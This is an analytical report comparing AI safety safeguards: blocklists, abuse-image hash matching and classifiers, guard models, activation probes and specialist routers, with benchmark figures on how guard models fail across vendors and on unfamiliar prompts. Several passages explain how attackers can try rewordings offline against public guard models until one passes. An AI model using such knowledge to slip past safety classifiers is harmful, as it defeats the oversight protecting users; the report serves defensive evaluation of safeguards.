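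Every working blocklist of IP addresses must include 127.0.0.2 and must not include 127.0.0.1. A mail server that regularly looks up both can detect when a list has started to block everything or has gone empty. An AI provider could test a hosted guard model similarly, by regularly sending it one item that it should always flag and one that it should always pass. This would catch an outage or a gross misconfiguration but not a gradual loss of accuracy. Lewis and Sergeant found that few administrators monitored their blocklists well, so a provider would do better to automate the test.

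### Known images and new ones

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most places, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Unlike spam fighters, platforms therefore can't share the images they want to detect, but they can share hashes, the digital fingerprints used in hash matching.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. Hash matching for abuse images therefore often uses perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The software treats two images as copies if their hashes differ in only a few bits. Allowing more bits to differ catches more altered copies but makes it more likely that two unrelated pictures will match.

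OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends hash lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. NCMEC's lists include one for AI-generated material, and the Internet Watch Foundation offers small companies a matching service that takes little technical skill to set up. AI companies already use such databases. Runway, which makes AI video tools, scans every user upload against hashes of known material, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

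This check misses a new image until someone has found it, confirmed what it shows and added its hash to a list. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) attributes the growing supply of new material partly to sextortion, in which offenders use sexual images to blackmail their victims, and partly to generative AI. AI-generated images are still a small share of the total, but Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) reports that the technology has made abusive images faster to produce and more realistic. Offenders can also use it to alter innocent photographs of real children, and the altered images would not be on any list until someone reported them.

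Hash matching still produced most of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. That share doesn't measure how much new material went undetected, because a company can report only what it detects.

### A shared classifier for new images

To catch new images, a platform needs a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows abuse. Companies have shared such classifiers for some time. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, sells one, and Safer by Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Stability AI, Slack and Bluesky as customers. OpenAI has run Thorn's classifier on user uploads, according to OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. Google offers another classifier. But Rodriguez and colleagues write that the field depends on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers", whose makers had published little about how well they work.

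On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that is the closest current example of what a shared safeguard for AI providers might look like. OpenAI runs it and offers it free through its API to organisations it approves. NCMEC helped design the classifier, and OpenAI trained and tested it on access-controlled material from past cases. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

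To get approval, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. That requirement could have excluded many small companies, so OpenAI connected the classifier to Coop, ROOST's free review tool, from the first day. Coop runs on an organisation's own servers, where it queues flagged images for trained reviewers, records their decisions, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. It already supported hash matching and Google's classifier. ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the release, says Coop is the only free tool that offers both review and reporting. It also says that thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing, and argues that many of them are willing to report but lack the tools.

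OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse (counts invented for illustration), the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so reviewers would have about half as many images to check. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

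Three early users also published results, but each measured something different, so another company couldn't predict its own results from them. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans. SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall for one kind of image.

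OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how a model was built, how it performed in tests and where it is weak. ROOST calls it the first for any classifier of abuse images. In its most serious finding, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

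Every company that adopts the classifier also takes on this gap. Nobody can say whether switching to a rival would help, since the rivals publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Camille François of ROOST, argue that disclosing such a gap makes it possible to fix. They expect similar gaps in other classifiers, because researchers have long found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of these tools, and ROOST has begun research into their accuracy.

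### How far the comparison with guard models holds

When a mail server checks a blocklist, it gets a finding that the operator has already made about one address. A guard model instead classifies content that its developer has never seen, each time an AI provider uses it. It can therefore catch a new image or an unfamiliar request, but it can also be wrong in ways that nobody has had a chance to check.

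Blocklists involve judgement. Spamhaus uses automated tools to spot the traffic patterns of infected machines, and someone has to choose how much suspicious traffic justifies an entry. But the operator makes that judgement once, before publishing the entry, and can withdraw the entry later. Abuse-image filtering already combines classifiers with lists. A classifier flags a new image, a reviewer confirms it, and its hash can then go on a list that filters use to detect later copies without further judgement.

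That combination works less well for text. A spammer on a blocklist has to find another machine to send from, which takes some effort, but someone whose harmful prompt is on a list can just reword it. Shared lists of known jailbreaks could stop people from copying and pasting them, but a provider would still need a guard model for everything else.

Sharing a hosted guard model requires far more trust than sharing a blocklist, because the model's operator receives the full prompt or image. A blocklist query contains the sender's IP address and nothing from the message, although Levine notes that operators can estimate from their query logs how much mail passes through the servers that use their lists.

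A list makes appeals much easier. According to Spamhaus, when a server rejects mail during delivery, the sender gets a notice identifying the cause. The sender can look up the address, fix the problem and ask for removal, and the operator can delete that entry without changing any others.

A guard model's mistake can't be fixed by deleting an entry, as it can in a blocklist or hash database. If the model wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses, the provider can overrule the verdict, but the model will flag the same question again, and probably at other providers with similar settings. To correct the score, the developer has to retrain the model or someone has to rewrite the policy, and either change could alter verdicts on other content. Coop's appeals process can correct one organisation's decision about one image, but it doesn't change the classifier that OpenAI runs for everyone.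 Guard models that write out their reasoning at least give users something to dispute, though that reasoning isn't always reliable.

Lists are also faster to correct than conventional guard models. A list of active spam sources may change every few minutes, and Lewis and Sergeant describe one popular operator that responds to faults by switching off the broken detector and deleting every entry it produced. To correct a conventional guard model, its developer has to retrain it. Providers that run their own copies then have to install the update and may need to adjust their thresholds, because the new version can give different scores to the same content.

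Guard models that take a written policy as input narrow this gap considerably. A provider can add a rule and use it on the next request, though it would be wise to test the rule on ordinary traffic first. Guard models also need fewer urgent updates than lists, because a good one can detect a new example of a familiar harm without any change, while a blocklist misses a new spammer until someone adds the address.

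Publishing a filter helps the people it is meant to stop, and this risk is greater for guard models than for spam blocklists. Spammers can look up their own addresses on a public blocklist, but learning that an address is listed doesn't get their mail delivered. Blocklist operators still keep some things secret, such as the location of spam traps (email addresses set up to attract spam). Lewis and Sergeant ask operators to publish their criteria but not their exact algorithms, and warn that abusers may exploit rules that are too explicit.

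An attacker who downloads a guard model can try thousands of rewordings on a private computer until one passes, and no provider will see the failed attempts. OpenAI avoids this with its image classifier by keeping the model on its own servers and approving each user, although the model card describes the classifier's design, training and weak spots. A provider that keeps its users' content in-house by running a guard model with public weights, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, can't get the same protection. It can make attacks harder by adding private checks or training its copy further, but with each private change it shares less of its safeguard with other providers.

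## Does a safeguard carry over to other vendors' models and to new versions?

When a provider replaces its AI model, a check on users' messages still handles much the same text because the users haven't changed, but a check on the model's answers has to handle a different style of writing. The new model may write longer answers, word its refusals differently, or surround a harmful answer with more warnings. A guard model trained to recognise harm in one vendor's answers may therefore misjudge answers from another vendor's model, or from a new version of the same vendor's model.

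An input check gives a prompt the same verdict whether it is going to Claude or Gemini, because the protected model plays no part in the score. A change of model can still make the check less accurate, because people send new kinds of requests to a model that can run code or read a whole software project, and guard models can misjudge unfamiliar requests.

Output checks usually read the prompt as well as the answer, and some rely heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues had three versions of Llama Guard judge a blank response to 100 safe prompts and 100 unsafe ones. A blank response is harmless in either case, but the average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after the safe prompts and only 16% to 29% after the unsafe ones. An output check that mostly judges the prompt again would move easily between vendors, but it would also tend to flag correct refusals.

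### Nine guard models and ten response models

In the same work, from October 2024, Liu and colleagues directly tested whether output checks carry over. They ran nine guard models on 540 replies to jailbreak prompts, with 33 to 69 replies from each of ten open-weight models of the time. Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44.4 to 74.6 depending on which model wrote the replies, and WildGuard's from 80.0 to 94.5. The table separates the replies of Meta's Llama 2 from the rest.

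| Guard model | F1 on Llama 2's replies | Range of F1 on the other nine models' replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 | 54.2–74.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.4 | 70.0–88.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 | 73.8–91.2 |
| Aegis (defensive) | 31.2 | 60.3–89.3 |
| Aegis (permissive) | 33.3 | 56.3–83.3 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 70.6 | 86.2–100 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 80.0 | 84.4–100 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 | 74.2–92.6 |
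| WildGuard | 80.0 | 81.6–94.5 |

Eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 scores on Llama 2's replies. Guard models may misread the way Llama 2 writes, or few of its replies may have been harmful, which also lowers F1. Liu and colleagues report how many replies each model contributed but not how many were harmful, so the cause is unclear.

All nine scores on Llama 2's 69 replies are possible with as few as 6 harmful replies. In that case, Llama Guard would get its 44.4 by catching two of the six and wrongly flagging one harmless reply, which means it would judge 64 of the 69 correctly, or 93%. WildGuard would get its 80.0 by catching four of the six with no false alarms, and one more catch would raise its score to 90.9. The true number of harmful replies may be higher, but if it is near six, these scores depend on only a few replies.

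A guard model's F1 can vary widely between test sets just because harmful replies are rarer in some of them. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them. Its F1 would be about 0.61 on a set with 6 harmful replies out of 69, and about 0.93 on a set with 24 out of 33 (an invented share, in a set the size of the smallest one). That difference is nearly as large as the gap between MD-Judge's worst and best scores, even though this guard model's error rates are the same on both sets.

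Excluding Llama 2 shrinks the average gap between a guard model's best and worst F1 from 32 points to 19. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to chance, since three of the other models contributed fewer than 40 replies each, and some may again come from differences in the share of harmful text. So the experiment gives only weak evidence that changing vendors makes a guard model less accurate.

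The comparison gives much better evidence about which guard model to choose, because the guard models judge the same mix of replies. WildGuard beat Llama Guard on all ten sets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training data. Llama Guard was trained on replies from Meta's own Llama models, and Nvidia's guard model, Aegis, was trained on replies from Mistral's. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on replies from many models.

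That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The HarmBench classifiers had an advantage because the 540 replies come from the validation set their developers used to build them. WildGuard differs from Llama Guard in other ways, including its training on refusals. If familiarity were all that mattered, Llama Guard should have done well on Llama 2's replies, though a shortage of harmful replies could hide such an effect. A cleaner test would train the same guard model twice, once on one vendor's replies and once on the same number of replies from many vendors. Until someone does that, a provider that expects to change models has a reasonable but unproven case for preferring a guard model trained on varied replies.

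### Why a common threshold may not fit

Researchers call the average gap between a guard model's confidence and its accuracy the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues computed it for each response model by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a guard model classifies 60 replies. On 40 of them its confidence averages 96%, but it gets 34 right, or 85%, a gap of 11 points. On the other 20 its confidence averages 70% and it gets 13 right, or 65%, a gap of 5 points. Its ECE is 40/60 × 11 + 20/60 × 5, or 9 points.

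Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5 points on Llama 2's replies to 49.4 on Solar's, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2 to 37.3. The small sample sizes inflate these figures, because a few dozen replies spread over 15 bins leave some bins nearly empty. Llama Guard was best calibrated on Llama 2's replies, even though its F1 was worst there. This is consistent with most of Llama 2's replies being harmless and easy to judge.

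An operator could correct a guard model's overconfidence by adjusting the threshold once if the error were the same everywhere, but not if it varies between vendors. Suppose that nine in ten of one vendor's answers with scores near 0.9 are harmful, but only six in ten of another's are. If a provider blocks both vendors' answers at 0.9, then among the answers it blocks near that score, one in ten from the first vendor and four in ten from the second will be harmless. A hosted service with one default threshold would impose that difference on its customers without anyone having chosen it.

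Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores by fitting one temperature for each guard model on a separate dataset and applying it to every response model. The average ECE fell by less than three points for eight of the guard models and rose slightly for MD-Judge. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data because it estimates a guard model's bias from its verdict on a blank input. It raised the average ECE for seven of the nine. Neither method replaces the slower work of labelling a sample of each protected model's answers and setting a threshold for each model.

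### From answers to actions

All ten response models are long out of date, as is the assumption that a safeguard mainly reads chat. An agent's record contains the user's instructions, every tool call with its arguments and results, and the agent's replies, often in the format of a software log. In the test runs from *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the median record had 11 tool calls and about one in twenty had 38 or more, and the harm may lie in just one of those calls.

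Guard models built for chat do badly on such records. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, compared guard models on three benchmarks. ATBench consists of long agent records. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench ask whether behaviour breaks a policy supplied with each item. The table gives F1 scores:

| Guard model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
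| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts and answers | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Prompts and answers | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Specialised guard models do well on their own format but can fail on others. PolicyGuard has the best score in the table on one benchmark and the worst on another. A provider that relied on specialists would need several of them and a way to decide which one to use for each input.

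UniGuard tries to avoid that. It uses a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets so that the same case could appear as a prompt, an answer, a conversation, an agent's record, or a record of several agents working together. It then trains the smallest Qwen3Guard on the results with three goals. The first is ordinary classification. The second, a contrastive goal, pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats and pushes those of different cases apart. The third, a calibration goal, compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives the right label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

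Without the contrastive goal, UniGuard's F1 on ATBench fell from 66.4 to 42.6. Removing the calibration goal hardly changed F1 but raised ECE on ATBench from 7.9 points to 26.4. Good calibration also saves reviewers' time, because UniGuard could decide 73% of the ATBench records itself and pass on the rest, compared with 34% without it. The extra training lowered F1 on ordinary prompts and answers by an average of only 0.35 points.

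However, an F1 in the sixties can make a guard model look better than it is, because flagging every record on a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe records gives an F1 of 66.7. The training cases are also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle new tools or new kinds of harm. They tested transfer between formats, not whether a guard model performs equally well on agents from different vendors.

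Feng and colleagues also found limited transfer. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the unsafe agent records from their own testing framework, and Qwen3Guard caught 47%. After the researchers trained Qwen3Guard further on data from the same framework, it caught 90%, and its F1 score rose from 63.7 to 94.1.

Most of that gain disappeared on R-Judge, a benchmark built by other researchers. The retrained model's F1 there was 68.4 and its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 59.4% accuracy for the original Qwen3Guard. The training seems to have made the guard model quicker to flag records without making it much better at telling safe from unsafe, although Feng and colleagues read the small improvement as a sign that the training generalises. Their figures imply that about 53% of R-Judge records are unsafe, and false positive rates can be calculated from that share. The original Qwen3Guard caught 32% of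 unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 10% of safe ones, while the retrained version caught 78% and wrongly flagged about 57%, so recall and false alarms rose by almost the same amount.

Llama Guard 3 caught every unsafe record in R-Judge only because it flagged nearly everything, including about 98% of the safe records. Its F1 of 69.5 was higher than the retrained model's. In another collection, it missed three quarters of the unsafe records. A provider therefore could not choose a sensible threshold for agent records from the model's reputation on chat.

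### Checking one action at a time

A safeguard can also judge each tool call separately, before it runs. This should make the safeguard more portable, because the tool determines the call's format. A command to delete a file looks the same whichever vendor's model wrote it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a check of this kind that allows an action, allows it with a warning, sends it to a person, or blocks it.

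The simplest version uses fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of the command. A set of 170 such rules gave exactly the right verdict on 95.4% of 630 actions of a familiar kind. On a new test of 189 realistic actions collected independently of the rules, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The rules let through 53% of the dangerous actions and interfered with 22% of the harmless ones. Yang then wrote extra rules for cloud software, using development examples from the same source as the new test. Accuracy rose only to 56% and did not change in three of the eight categories, including databases.

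An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may issue the same command to read a stored password, and no pattern in it can distinguish them, whatever the command's format. A language model that judges the action in context has more information to work with. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored between 83.6% and 85.2% on the same 189 actions, a difference of about three actions. A weaker model from DeepSeek scored 69.8% and interfered with 31% of harmless actions.

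Yang tested judge models from different vendors but did not vary the agents they checked. A judge could override the rules only when its confidence passed a threshold, and Yang found that this threshold had to be set separately for each judge's vendor. The Claude models were well calibrated and could work with a loose threshold, while GPT-5.5 flagged ambiguous actions too readily and needed a stricter one. So if a shared checking service replaced its judge model, its customers' results could change even if they had changed nothing.

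### Probes and the price of portability

Developers who run their own models can reduce computation by using probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. The protected model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation.

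In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's first system of this family, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used only external classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compare their own version of that design with three successors, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

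| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One external classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small external classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then an external classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last design, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025 and recorded what it would have refused, which was 0.050% of the traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false alarm rate was at most about 0.050%.

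The third and fourth rows show roughly how much more a portable safeguard costs to run. Another vendor could in principle put the two external classifiers in front of its own model, since they read only text, but they cost eight times as much to run as the system with the probe. Most of the difference comes from the first stage. The small external classifier reads all traffic and accounts for 77% of that design's cost, whereas the probe does the same job at almost no cost. The probe also sends about half as much traffic to the second stage. However, refusals were slightly lower without the probe, and it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

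Google DeepMind has put probes into service as well, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained theirs on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their chosen probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. The table shows how often each wrongly flagged harmless prompts:

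| Harmless prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short, ordinary | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long, ordinary | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short, about computer security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about computer security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

These rates come from test sets, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's share of live traffic. A rate of 0.7% would still mean 70,000 false alarms in 10 million ordinary requests, which makes a second stage attractive. When the probe sent only its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone. With another setting, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide.

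Probes can also fail when only the length of the text changes. A simple linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 99% of harmful requests placed in very long ones. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

### What a developer must redo for a new model

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the model whose activations it was trained on. If another model has a different number of layers, or a different number of activations in each layer, the old weights don't fit. Even if the sizes match, an activation in the same position may represent something else. Anthropic's early experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the production system for Sonnet 4.5 reads that model's own activations.

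When the protected model changes, the developer therefore has to run the labelled examples through the new model, collect its activations, and fit the probe's weights again. It must then choose a new threshold and, in a design like Anthropic's, check how much the probe should count in the combined score. The policy and the labelled examples can be reused, although the answers in them may come from older models. Fitting a linear probe takes little compute, and Cunningham and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond about a quarter of their training data. The larger burden is repeating this work for every release before the model goes into service.

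An external classifier needs less work for a new model. Its weights can stay the same, but its threshold may not suit the new model's answers. A provider can check this by labeling some of those answers, or at least by running the classifier on live traffic for a while without acting on its flags, as Anthropic did, to see whether the flag rate jumps.

It is unclear whether a probe trained on one model can be moved to another. Google also tried its probe designs on other models, but that tests whether the method carries over, not whether a trained probe does. Successive versions of one model may be similar enough for an old probe to keep some of its accuracy. Moving a probe between vendors would first require learning how one model's activations correspond to the other's, which takes access to both models' internals.

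Vendors with their own probes might still want to share the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and an external classifier overlap less than those of two external classifiers, so the two kinds of check work well together. A vendor could screen all its traffic with a private probe and send the suspicious 5% or so to a guard model that other companies also use. A business that only rents access to a model can't see the activations that a probe reads, so it would have to screen everything with an external check, at a higher price.

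## Does it recognise requests unlike those it was trained on?

A guard model learns to recognise harm from training examples. In use, it also has to classify requests that weren't among them, including some that attackers write to look unfamiliar. A high benchmark score is little reassurance if the model does well only on prompts like those in the benchmark.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

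*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, judging 85.3% of prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young concludes that buyers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests this Granite model as a possible choice for services that expect new attacks.

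The two sets are hard to compare, though, because 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard model that passes almost everything will score much worse on the new set simply because the set has so few harmless prompts to get right. Recall is a fairer measure, and Young's totals are detailed enough to work it out for each set:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | Harmless prompts not passed |
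|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% | 34% |

Recall on the new prompts is a range because Young doesn't report how each guard model did on the ten harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of the drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, going from nine in ten to about one in three.

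The size of the drop is still a poor way to choose a guard model. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half the harmful prompts in both sets and failed to pass a third of the harmless ones, so it had little accuracy to lose. The larger Granite Guardian 3.3 8B scored three points lower than the 5B model on the new prompts, within the margin of error of about eight points, and failed to pass far fewer harmless prompts. Most providers would be better off with the larger model, despite its drop of 38 points.

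Two of the ten guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. Young found this in 13.6% of responses from Nvidia's Nemotron guard model and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, and warns that this turns a safety tool into a source of harmful text. In most systems, however, users never see a guard model's output, which goes to a program that checks it for a verdict. If the program treats an unreadable verdict as a violation, as Mozilla.ai's adapter for a Nemotron model does, it blocks the request. Young seems to have scored unreadable output as an error, which would explain why Granite Guardian 3.2 5B misses half of the harmful prompts by one of Young's measures but lets through only 12.5% by another. A provider that blocked whatever it couldn't read might see much higher recall from this model than the table shows.

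The study has other weaknesses. The rows in its table of data sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The extra hundred are harmless prompts, and Young's breakdown by category matches the lower total, so one row is probably wrong and the recall figures above should hold. The labels are a bigger worry. Some sample prompts labelled harmful are questions a student or tradesperson might sincerely ask, and others concern a shop's refund rules, which general safety taxonomies don't usually cover. Some of the "misses" may therefore be disagreements about policy.

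Why Qwen3Guard fell so far is also unclear. Young suggests that developers may have trained their guard models on the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, and Young wrote them in ways expected to succeed, so a guard model that had never seen either set might miss more of them too. Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the same style as the public ones would help to separate these explanations. If it still caught nine in ten, contamination could not be the main cause.

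Young also looked for an easier way to predict generalisation, by wrapping each prompt in seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point across the templates, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied by almost 21. Young proposes that such stability may indicate how well a guard model will handle new attacks. But Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five models in this test and also had the largest drop on new prompts, so a provider still has to test on prompts that the developer has not seen.

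### A panel of specialists

Some requests are unfamiliar only because they come from a specialised field. *ExpGuard* (2026) argues that general guard models lack the vocabulary of finance, healthcare and law, and introduces one for those fields. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, and a guard model that doesn't know this may miss a deceptive request that uses the word. Similarly, *AgentDoG* (2026) attributes existing guard models' poor results on AI agents' records partly to training on short chats. General-purpose models did better on the same records.

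Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that it is hard to train one guard model to recognise every kind of harm because each kind needs a different dividing line between safe and unsafe. For example, an agent that deletes someone's emails without permission has acted unsafely, even though the text contains nothing hateful or violent. To test this argument, they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 items from nine existing datasets, relabelled under one taxonomy of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled each item, and human annotators decided the 12,327 items on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the categories.

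Their own system, RouteGuard, works like a hospital's triage desk. A router reads the conversation and decides which of five specialists should see it, if any. Each specialist is a small guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to report only the harms in its own domain. RouteGuard then combines their findings. The table compares specialists with single guard models trained on all the domains, using the average F1 over the categories in each domain:

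| Domain | Specialist (0.6B) | Single model (0.6B) | Single model (8B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The specialist model scored 11 points higher on agent safety than a single model 13 times its size, but the larger model did better on social risks such as hate speech. Specialisation therefore seems to help most with material that is least like ordinary chat.

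RouteGuard as a whole gained less than its best specialist. On new items from familiar datasets, its average F1 across categories was 71.0, against 70.5 for the best single model. Mo and colleagues also held back two datasets entirely, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data. On these, RouteGuard with its largest router scored an F1 of 53.0 for naming the right categories, against 46.4 for the best single model, a retrained Llama Guard 3. For telling safe from unsafe, the two scored almost the same, at 66.3 and 66.1. The improvement in naming categories would help a provider that blocks some categories and only logs others, but not one that blocks everything unsafe.

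RouteGuard looks much better against a retrained Qwen3Guard-8B, which scored only 36.9 at telling safe from unsafe on the held-out data. RouteGuard's router and specialists are also Qwen3Guard models, so splitting the task among several models helped the Qwen3Guard family.

Neither held-out dataset contains a truly new kind of harm, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test emerging threats or new languages. The router is a likely weak point in such cases. It can classify a request as harmless and skip all the specialists, so a hazard it misses never reaches the model trained to catch it. A provider could instead run all five specialists on everything. Together they have about 3 billion parameters, as many as Shieldstral, but the provider would then get false alarms from all five.

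The most useful feature of this design for a shared safeguard may be how it extends to new domains. When Mo and colleagues retrained single guard models on one new domain after another, the models got worse at classifying the harms they had learned earlier. RouteGuard largely avoided this by adding a new specialist, leaving the existing ones unchanged and retraining only the router, on a fifth of the data. A group with rare expertise could therefore contribute a single specialist without building a whole guard model.

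### A classifier for nuclear weapons

AI companies cannot collect expertise on nuclear weapons themselves. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what the models would reveal. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the NNSA and the department's national laboratories.

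Much of what the NNSA knows is classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply hand over its data. Instead, the NNSA listed indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on synthetic prompts modelled on examples from the NNSA, and sent the results to the agency, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

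In preliminary testing on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, the developers used more than 300 prompts. If the number was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. The test therefore cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that would cause problems in real use, where almost every conversation about nuclear matters is innocent.

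When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic describes the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors a percentage of Claude's traffic, and gives no recall or false positive rate for real conversations.

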